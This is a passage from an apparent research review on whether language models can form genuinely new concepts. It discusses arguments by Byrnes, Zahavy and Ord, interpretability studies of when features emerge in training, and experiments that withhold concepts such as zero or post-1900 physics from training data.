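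A critic replied that writing removes the limit on depth, because each token a model writes takes the result of its last layer back to its first. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain could have up to a million steps. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but the model could make up for this by writing good explanations. For example, once it had worked out that a matrix describes a way of moving every point in a space, it could write that down. Its early layers could then quickly turn the sentence into a representation that later tokens could use, so stored activity would substitute for changed weights.

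The critic added that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, to try several versions, and to notice when it hasn't understood a passage and look for a better explanation. The critic agreed that models at the time were bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations. The model's notes, he argued, are just more text, and the model still has only one pass per new token to make sense of the relevant parts. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The critic thought such a text might well exist for a near-future model.

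Byrnes and the critic disagree about chunking, in which a learner with limited resources must turn what it has worked out into a unit it can use with little computation. Byrnes thinks that learning many new ideas that build on one another requires changing the weights, while the critic thinks a well-chosen sentence may be enough.

Byrnes probably overestimates how much a model must understand in a single forward pass. A model doesn't need to understand all of linear algebra to write the next token. It can multiply two matrices one entry at a time by following a rule, and much of mathematics consists of such steps. Byrnes grants that a model could simulate a computer in its notes without understanding what the computer is doing. But a researcher also has to decide which steps are worth taking, and his doubt is more convincing there because that decision may require many of the new ideas at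 once. Neither side knows how many levels of new ideas a model could build up in its context, and only experiments can settle that.

For now, Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts. Both observations fit his theory, but they fit equally well with the view that models can learn new concepts from a prompt, though unreliably.

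His theory also conflicts with the popular view that very long contexts could lead to continual learning. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* proposes this route and reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold per year. If Byrnes is right, longer contexts will help a model keep track of facts but won't let it master a new field, because the number of layers stays the same.

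If his broader argument is sound, the formation claim is false for any system that must build new concepts while its weights are fixed. The sufficiency claim is also false, unless developers can get the new concepts into the weights by further training. By his definition, a system that kept training on its own discoveries would count as truly learning. He doubts that language models could make this work without outside help, but he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell. His argument doesn't count against the coverage claim, since he thinks pretraining gives models a decent understanding of nearly everything people have written.

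### Explanations that the data don't call for

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind draws on the history of physics to argue that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces a new theory. Induction finds a rule in many examples, and deduction works out what follows from a rule. Abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling, as a doctor does when she infers an infection from a fever.

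His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no known errors. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why all bodies fall alike. Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from its predicted path, but astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction error would have had hardly any error left to reduce. It might well have added a planet rather than rebuilt physics with curved space and time, because the new theory at first made physics more complicated and only later simplified it.

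Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he knew what falling and accelerating feel like, which a language model does not. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model, a simulation in which a system can take actions and see what would happen.

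Zahavy grants that a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations.

The point about missing errors is the best part of the argument, because it gives a real example of a concept that would have barely improved predictions when it was new. But prediction errors aren't the only reason to look for a new theory. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was troubled by a conflict between two existing theories: Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy says a modern AI system could plausibly find such a conflict by searching the scientific literature.

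Zahavy gives much less support for the claim that language models can't perform abduction. A model that finds the bug behind a failed software test has inferred a cause from its effect. He himself says that solving the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark takes abduction, since the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. That leaves the imagined experiment as the step models might lack. But physicists had already written that all bodies fall alike, and anyone can describe in words how it feels to be pressed into a seat. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but this doesn't show that another system couldn't reach the same idea through words.

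If Zahavy is right, the formation claim is false for theories of the physical world, so the sufficiency claim is false too. He does not dispute the coverage claim. He limits his proposal about simulation to the physical sciences and suggests that in mathematics a system could explore formal structures instead. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore don't refute his argument.

### Generalizing into a new dimension

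The philosopher Toby Ord describes mathematically what trained models might be missing. Interpolation estimates values between known data points, and extrapolation estimates values beyond them. Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a third operation, hyperpolation, which estimates values at points that lie in a direction in which the known points don't vary.

He defines all three using weighted sums of the known points, with weights that add to 1. If every weight is between 0 and 1, the result is an interpolation. If some weights have to fall outside that range, it is an extrapolation. If no weights produce the new point, it is a hyperpolation. For example, if the known points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), the point (3, 0) is an interpolation, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The point (6, 0) is an extrapolation, with weights of −0.5 and 1.5. The point (2, 3) is a hyperpolation,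 because both known points have a second coordinate of 0 and no weights can produce a 3.

It may seem impossible to say anything useful about such a point, but sometimes the data contain a strong hint. Ord imagines scientists who have measured a wavy curve along a line and found that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 in cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), which is cos(r), where r is the distance from a central point. This describes a circular ripple like the one a pebble makes in a pond. The scientists had measured a slice through the ripple, along a line 20 units from its center. The complete pattern is simpler than the slice, which is a good reason to believe in it, although no measurements were taken off that line. Ord sees a close link to abduction and suggests that discoveries such as quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry also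 took science in new directions.

In 2024 he thought that generative AI was poor at this, citing its apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science. That evidence is out of date. Zahavy mentions AI systems that produced verified solutions to open research questions in 2025, and models proved much harder theorems in 2026. It is a separate question whether any of these results required a new direction or only a long search in familiar ones.

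Ord's categories are also hard to apply to real models. A color photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it is a point in a space of three million dimensions. A million photographs can span at most 999,999 of those dimensions. Almost any new photograph would lie outside them, so by the strict definition a program that recognized a cat in it would be hyperpolating. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) similarly argues that the chance of a new example lying among the old ones, as interpolation requires, falls to zero as the number of dimensions grows, unless the amount of data grows exponentially. Ord's solution is to measure from the lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, that natural data tend to lie close to. But nobody knows what that surface looks like for ideas expressed in text, so it is hard to tell when a model has left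 it.

He also notes that some AI systems hyperpolate well. They can turn a single photograph into a short film by predicting pixels at times the photograph doesn't include. They learned to do this from many films, so they can generalize from a photograph in a new direction without going far beyond their training data. Perhaps a model could learn to form concepts in the same way, from many examples of people doing so. That is close to what Byrnes says imitation can't achieve, though producing a few seconds of film requires far less accumulated learning than developing a new science.

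If models couldn't hyperpolate in the space of ideas, the formation claim would be false, and so would the sufficiency claim for anyone who expects AGI to open new fields, but the coverage claim would stand. Ord doesn't argue that the limit is permanent, and his discussion of evolution gives a reason to doubt that it is. Random changes to the letters of an organism's DNA can produce bodies unlike any before, and the environment eliminates the failures. Language is a similar code. As Ord remarks, somebody could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes far beyond the book's ideas. A language model can therefore write down an idea that lies outside everything it has read. The search problem remains, and is hardest in fields where no experiment or automatic check can quickly test an idea.

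## Concepts found inside trained models

Researchers can check some of these arguments by looking inside networks. Under the working definition, a concept must group cases, be available for different purposes and support inferences about new cases. These properties require different tests, and a representation can pass one and fail another.

### How researchers look for a concept

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Pythia-410M, a small open model, uses 1,024 numbers per token. A probe is a simple formula fitted to the activations to predict a property of the text. To look for angular momentum, for example, a researcher could run thousands of descriptions of rotating bodies through a model and find the weighted sum of its activations that best matches the true values. If the same sum gives the right values for new descriptions, the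 activations contain the information in an accessible form. The weights in the sum define a direction in the space of possible activations.

However, a probe may succeed by memorizing its training examples. Given enough of them, it can learn that "teacher" is a noun even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a group. To correct for this, researchers train a second probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. If the first probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and the second scores 70% on random labels, memorization can't explain the 25-point difference.

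Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations and see how the network's prediction changes. For example, after "The teachers near the desk", removing the activity that marks a plural subject should make "are" less likely compared with "is". If the prediction stays the same, the network wasn't relying on that activity.

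Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, but they don't have to choose one before training a sparse autoencoder. This separate network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations from just a few of them. People or language models then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. But autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn different features, according to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). A feature for a concept that nobody has would also be hard to label, because the passages might seem to have nothing in common. All these methods are therefore better suited to testing the coverage claim than the formation claim.

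*Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that the differences between dictionaries are a particular problem for following a feature through training. A crosscoder solves this problem by learning one dictionary for many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Each feature has a separate direction for each checkpoint. Where the feature is absent, the crosscoder's training shrinks that direction to almost nothing, so the direction's length shows how strongly the feature is present.

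### When concepts form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Early in training, the loss fell quickly, but hardly any lasting features formed. The models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and reached full strength at different times later.

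Simpler features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When an unusual name comes up a second time, an induction feature responds to its first part and helps predict the rest from the earlier appearance. That requires information about which token came before which, so the later features probably build on the earlier ones. The overall trend was modest, though. When Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time the features peaked, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

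Interventions by Ge and colleagues showed that the smaller model used these features. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen preserved it.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also found that the number of new features per training step fell about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training. But if the rate then held steady, the remaining 99% would still produce more than twice as many new features as the first 1% would at the rate before the fall.

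A language model can keep learning after its test scores level off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed three models with about a billion weights each. Pythia-1B went from near chance to over 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Some of its early features detected pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while a later one responded to plural nouns for people. OLMo-1B mostly stopped improving on the test after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

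These results are good evidence that predicting text produces concepts nobody specified, and that models use them. Most of these concepts are grammatical ones that linguists named long ago, so the results support the coverage claim.

### The loss as a guide to concept learning

The loss fell fastest when few features were forming, so the loss alone is a poor indicator of concept learning. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) developed a more specific measure. They followed 12 properties of text, including word frequency, part of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each checkpoint they calculated how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the activations, and what share of this sensitivity lay along the directions that a probe used to read each property.

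In Pythia-410M, the probe for part of speech uses 15 of the 1,024 dimensions, so by chance its share would be about 1.5%. A share of 6% would be four times as much, which gives a score of 2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. Wang and colleagues subtract the score for a control task and call the result Concept Energy. If it is positive, the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than memorized labels can explain.

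From step 64 onward, about nine in ten measurements of the pressure from the loss were positive. This pressure first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But the order depends on how one dates the pressure. Half of its total had built up before the score's steepest rise for only four properties in each model.

The pressure also peaked more than once in nearly half of the cases (a case is one property in one layer). For word frequency, it sometimes dropped and then rose again. A concept may therefore still be changing after a probe can read it. A probe can also read information that doesn't yet affect the output much. In Pythia-410M, the probe for subject–verb agreement improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own choice of verbs improved fastest around step 1,400.

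Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy measures pressure from the loss and does not show that a model uses a concept. Their sample is also too small to test rare scientific ideas, which are the difficult cases for the compression argument. They estimated the loss's sensitivity from at most 8,000 positions in Wikipedia text, and a concept that helps once in 10 million tokens would almost certainly not appear in a sample that size.

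### Teaching a finished model new concepts

In continual pretraining, developers train a base model further on new text. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* by teaching models 1,000 concepts with invented names. They took real concepts, half concrete ones like "dog" and half abstract ones like "love", and replaced their names in a database of facts. A model might read that a made-up animal can run, and later have to complete the same fact in a differently worded sentence. Yao and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated text to see what they forgot.

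For each concept, Yao and colleagues also looked for its circuit, a small part of the network that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. The model tended to learn concepts with denser circuits better, with a correlation of about 0.45 in GPT-2 Large, and later to forget them more, with a similar correlation. Part of this link between learning and forgetting may be an artifact. The researchers measured learning as the rise in a score during the first stage and forgetting as its fall during the second. If the score between the stages is too high by chance, both measures go up.

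Concepts interfered with each other more when they were similar. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept along with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when it learned the concept along with the 100 least similar. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the figures were 0.78 and 0.89. This matters for a system that would learn new fields through further training, because the ideas within a field are closely related. But earlier knowledge can also help. Models that first learned which categories a concept belongs to learned its synonyms and antonyms 64% better.

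The concepts in Yao and colleagues' experiment were new only in name. A model that reads that an invented word refers to a four-legged animal that barks and chases cats can connect the word to what it already knows about dogs. The experiment shows how models attach names and facts, but it provides little evidence about whether they could form an idea they lacked. Testing that requires removing the concept itself from the data before training a model on it.

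### A board game and a solar system

Othello-GPT was an early sign that a model trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface statistics. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or describing one. As Kumar, Clune and colleagues recount in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the network's activations encoded the state of the board. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to change a disc's color, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using this representation to predict moves.

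Later analysis found that the network computed the state of the board using many narrow rules rather than general ones. One such rule was that if somebody has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. A person would apply the same rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on board-game moves apply what they have learned to new tasks. They fine-tuned each network on many small, artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board. A network that relies on that state should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating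 identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with the same architecture but without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network doesn't need to tell those boards apart to predict a legal next move. This finding is compatible with the Othello-GPT results, because the activations can contain information about the whole board even if the network carries only part of it over to a new task.

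In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, even for new systems. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, and a program that searches for a formula to fit them found a different nonsensical one for each of five groups of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. When they gave a model the true masses, relative positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

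The result is strong evidence that a network can predict very well without having the concept a physicist would use. But in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network learned only a rough map of space, which makes distances much harder to calculate.

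Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100, a network represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, including the long and short axes of the ellipse, but represented the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian, after Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who explained them.

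The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by prediction error alone would therefore have favored the ellipse. The researchers got a network to learn the force by limiting its input to the recent past, which they already knew was all Newton's law needs. Their task was also simpler than the original, since the sun's pull had the same strength in every system.

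Even so, these networks provide some support for the formation claim. Their data consisted of coordinates, with no text about ellipses or forces, so they had to learn both of these useful representations during training. The Keplerian networks also represented the two numbers needed to calculate a planet's angular momentum. Per unit of mass, it equals b/√a in these simulations, where a and b are half the ellipse's long and short axes. However, Liu and colleagues didn't probe for angular momentum itself, and a network could represent a and b without combining them into a quantity that it could also apply to a spinning skater.

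### The same output from different representations

Kumar and colleagues argue that networks trained in the usual way often represent concepts badly, even when their output is perfect. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image came from a small network that computes a color for every point, and breeding changed the networks. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure as the skull's network, gave it random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same picture.

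The two pictures look the same, but the networks differ inside. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, no symmetry appears until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because one idea, such as the shape of both halves of a face, exists as several disconnected pieces, and things that should be independent affect one another.

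Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods of addition. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they say a larger model may just have covered more cases without unifying them. The weakness would then show up where data are scarce, including at the edge of human knowledge. They also suggest that the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, whereas language models encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time.

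The skull is weak evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains little from learning that skulls are symmetrical. A network trained to draw a million skulls might have to learn this. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured concept, but say the extra examples might just produce more fragments.

Other experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't always lead to fracture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied networks that learned to predict sequences produced by several independent hidden processes. The networks represented each process separately, even when they had more than enough room to represent every combination. With ten hidden switches, for example, a network would track ten switches instead of 1,024 combinations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found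 that gradient descent can produce well-organized solutions in image-drawing networks like those in Picbreeder, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* supports the view that the search process matters. AI agents replaced the people choosing images, and a skull they bred changed more smoothly under small alterations than one trained directly by gradient descent. These studies show that fracture can occur, depending on the network, the data and the route training takes. They don't establish how common it is in large language models, where nobody can display everything a unit does in a single picture.

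### Changing the training objective

If predicting tokens produces poor concepts, developers could reward networks for learning better ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, which two of the researchers behind the skull experiment helped to develop. A second network learns to compress the main network's activations, and the main network's loss penalizes activations that are hard to compress. This encourages regular patterns, and networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more orderly representations.

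They also tried it on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. An ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands of steps. After about 79,000 steps, it could solve nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. With the new penalty, the typical network reached the same point in about a twelfth of the steps. Both networks used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. Without it, the speedup could exceed 100-fold.

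*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) introduces CoCoMix, a method for training language models. CoCoMix uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in an existing model and selects those that matter most for predicting the next token. A new model learns to predict these features as well as the token, then combines the predicted features into a vector that it can use in later computation. In a model with 1.38 billion weights, CoCoMix matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens.

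Meta's Large Concept Model of 2024 predicts a vector for the whole next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into words. Its developers use "concept" to mean roughly the meaning of a sentence, which is much looser than a reusable idea like angular momentum. They reported that it outperformed other models of its size when it summarized text in languages it had not trained on. However, the sentence vectors came from an existing encoder that already covered 200 languages.

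These gains are evidence of better efficiency. The features that CoCoMix teaches come from a model that had already learned them by predicting tokens, so ordinary training can produce those concepts. In the division experiment, the ordinary network eventually learned the task too, but someone who stopped training after 70,000 steps might have concluded that it couldn't. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any failure after limited training. Efficiency could still determine whether a model acquires a concept in practice, if the concept is so rare in the data that ordinary training would need more text than exists. Showing that ordinary training can't produce an ability even in principle would require a new objective that succeeds on a task where ordinary training stops improving, however long it continues.

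## Experiments that keep a concept out of the training data

The most direct way to test the formation claim is to remove a concept from the training data and see whether the model comes to use it anyway. In an online discussion, one participant proposed doing this with angular momentum. Another predicted that a reasoning model that had never read about angular momentum, given several problems that depend on it, would notice the same product of position and momentum in all of them and then use it to answer new questions. The first participant replied that this would not be very surprising, and by then had begun to doubt that the experiment was well defined.

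The author was unsure what to delete. Removing the phrase "angular momentum" would not be enough, because the idea also appears under other names. Kepler's second law, published in 1609, states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept each second is ½rv, where r is the length of the line and v is the planet's speed at right angles to it. The planet's angular momentum is mrv, where m is its mass, so a model that had read Kepler's law would only need to multiply the area swept each second by 2m to get it. The author also wondered whether to delete the cross product and later ideas whose definitions use angular momentum.

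If researchers delete too little, the concept stays in the data in less obvious forms. If they delete too much, the model lacks the materials that physicists had, so researchers can't judge its abilities from its failure. To avoid this problem, they can pick a concept simple enough that they can control every example of it, or train only on text from before the concept existed.

### Arithmetic without zero

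Zeng and colleagues took the first route. They asked whether a language model that had learned arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 could work out how zero behaves. By their account, more than 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' mark for an empty place, which distinguished 3,601 from 61, and AD 628, when the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number.

They started from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They turned numbers below a million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", and then dropped every document that still contained symbols such as + or =. They made an exception for common forms of dates and times. About 45% of the documents remained. They trained a model with GPT-2's design and size, 124 million weights, to predict this text. They confirmed that this model gave arithmetic problems much lower probabilities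 than a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

The models next trained on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit terms, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None had zero as a term or as the answer. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10, where it marked an empty place, roughly as the Babylonian placeholder did. Each model trained for 50,000 steps of 64 sums, or 320 passes through the set. The test had 1,000 sums with zero as a term or as the answer, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

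All four models failed: a small network with 800,000 weights, a GPT-2-sized network with no language training, and two that had first trained on filtered or unfiltered text. They learned the ordinary sums, but their accuracy on sums with zero did not improve. The researchers broke down the errors from only one run. When the correct answer was 0, 59% of that model's wrong answers were −1. When zero was one of the terms, three-quarters of the errors matched treating zero as a 4 or a 5, so that 2 + 6 + 0 came to 12 or 13. Four and five are near the middle of the range from 1 to 9, so the model may have been treating an unfamiliar symbol as a typical digit.

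A few examples made a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 sums containing zero to the training set, the model with language pretraining got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a model without language pretraining to do equally well (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

Zeng and colleagues see this as support for the idea that language helps people build new mathematical concepts. The filtered text still contained words like "nothing", and probably "zero" itself, which a model could have linked to the new symbol. But they didn't test whether pretraining on something other than language would have helped as much. Once training includes solved sums with zero, the model learns the concept from examples, as it does any other concept in its data.

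To see whether zero was special, they withheld each of the other digits in turn. The model handled digits in the middle of the range best and 0 and 9 worst. In base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, the hardest were 0 and 7. Zero may therefore be hard more because it sits at the end of the range than because it is a deep concept. Even with digits in the middle, the model tended to be off by one. When it had never trained on 5, about 80% of its errors on sums containing a 5 were consistent with reading the 5 as a 6. In Ord's terms, zero only requires extrapolating from the other digits, which ought to be easier than generalizing in a new direction.

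These models are tiny by current standards, and they had to answer immediately. A model that could reason in writing might count down from 3 and try to continue past 1. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues tested two open models with about a billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, and both also failed.

The appendix result exposes a weakness in the test. Llama had trained on up to 9 trillion tokens of public text and code, which are full of zeros. To stop it from relying on that knowledge, the researchers replaced every digit and sign with a new token it had never seen. Llama still failed, apparently because nothing in the sums connected what it knew about zero to the new symbol. So a model could fail this test either because it can't form the concept or because it doesn't recognize where the concept applies.

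No correct answer in the training sums started with 0, so training also lowered the probability of the right response to 3 − 3. The study is good evidence that small networks don't extend a rule to a symbol when nothing in their training encourages it, but weak evidence about large models that can write out their reasoning.

### Why a modern model can't just pretend

The second route is to train a model only on old text. This takes much more compute than telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1900, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question.

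Disguising a historical case works somewhat better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights chose between two rival explanations in each of five pairs. Three pairs came from history, and the researchers constructed the other two. One explanation in each pair reinterpreted what scientists already had, as Einstein did with equations that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had explained by the ether, a medium thought to carry light. The model picked the reinterpretation 87% of the time when it saw the original names, but only 48% of the time when other names replaced them, which is no better than guessing.

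Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even in disguise, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever its symbols are called. The figures are rough, with 60 trials per condition. Names also helped with the two constructed pairs, so the model may have been using the meanings of the words as well as its memory of who turned out to be right. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any test of discovery on a model whose training data included the answer.

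### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model only on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He called the project Machina Mirabilis. Its main model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion weights and was pretrained on about 22 billion tokens.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, describes how Hla continued pretraining the model on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics, and then used reinforcement learning on "contradictions", which are observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. They included radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but not faster ones, while bluer light makes them faster. This is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905, Einstein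 explained it by proposing that light arrives in separate packets whose energy depends on the light's color.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, summarizes a report in Nature on how the model did. Hla described observations like these to the model and also gave it Einstein's elevator, the thought experiment about an accelerating box. In response to the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Most of the time it failed, producing plausible language about physics that imitated old books, with little sign that it understood how the observations were related.

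The remark about pulses is less impressive than it first looks, because Newton argued in 1704 that light consists of small particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length. Someone who knew the right answer also picked the remark out of the output. The idea would count as a concept only if the model used it, for example to predict that dim blue light can free electrons when bright red light can't.

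The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. In 1900 the photoelectric effect was one puzzle among many, and a physicist had to decide that it was worth years of attention, whereas the model received it already labeled as a problem. The elevator thought experiment helped even more. Even a success would not have refuted Zahavy, because the prompt contained the step that he thinks language models can't take.

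Later knowledge can also get in through rewards. If a grader gives higher marks to answers that resemble modern physics, the model gets some information about modern physics from each mark, and this can add up to a lot of guidance over thousands of attempts. The description of version 6 reports a score of 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, but it doesn't give the scale or the score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the rewards contributed.

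The failures are also hard to interpret because GPT-1900 is a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version scored 23.9% on the harder part of a grade-school science test. Guessing would score about 25%, since most of the questions have four options. Modern wording may be part of the problem. On a different test, of everyday common sense, the model's score rose from 32% to 36% when the researchers rewrote the questions in the prose of the 1800s. But a model that can't do grade-school science was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics. It also has to fit both the problem and all of its reasoning into a context window of only 2,048 tokens.

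A companion model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. Its cutoff is just before Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion without gravity. According to the model's description, its knowledge includes Lorentz's electron theory and Max Planck's early work on energy but not relativity or the photon. This makes it better for testing reinterpretation, since Lorentz had already published most of the equations Einstein needed. The description doesn't include such a test.

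### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on web text. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of old text from those of a small model.

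Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language and number skills but worse on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects and errors in the scanned text. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

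To study forecasting, the researchers gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured its loss on each. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This shows the cutoff mostly worked, but it isn't yet evidence that Talkie can forecast. A model that could predict where the science of 1930 was heading should have a smaller rise than one that couldn't, but nobody knows what a good forecaster's loss curve would look like.

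The programming test comes closer to testing concept formation, because no digital computers existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed their old-text models some short Python programs and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to a program in the prompt.

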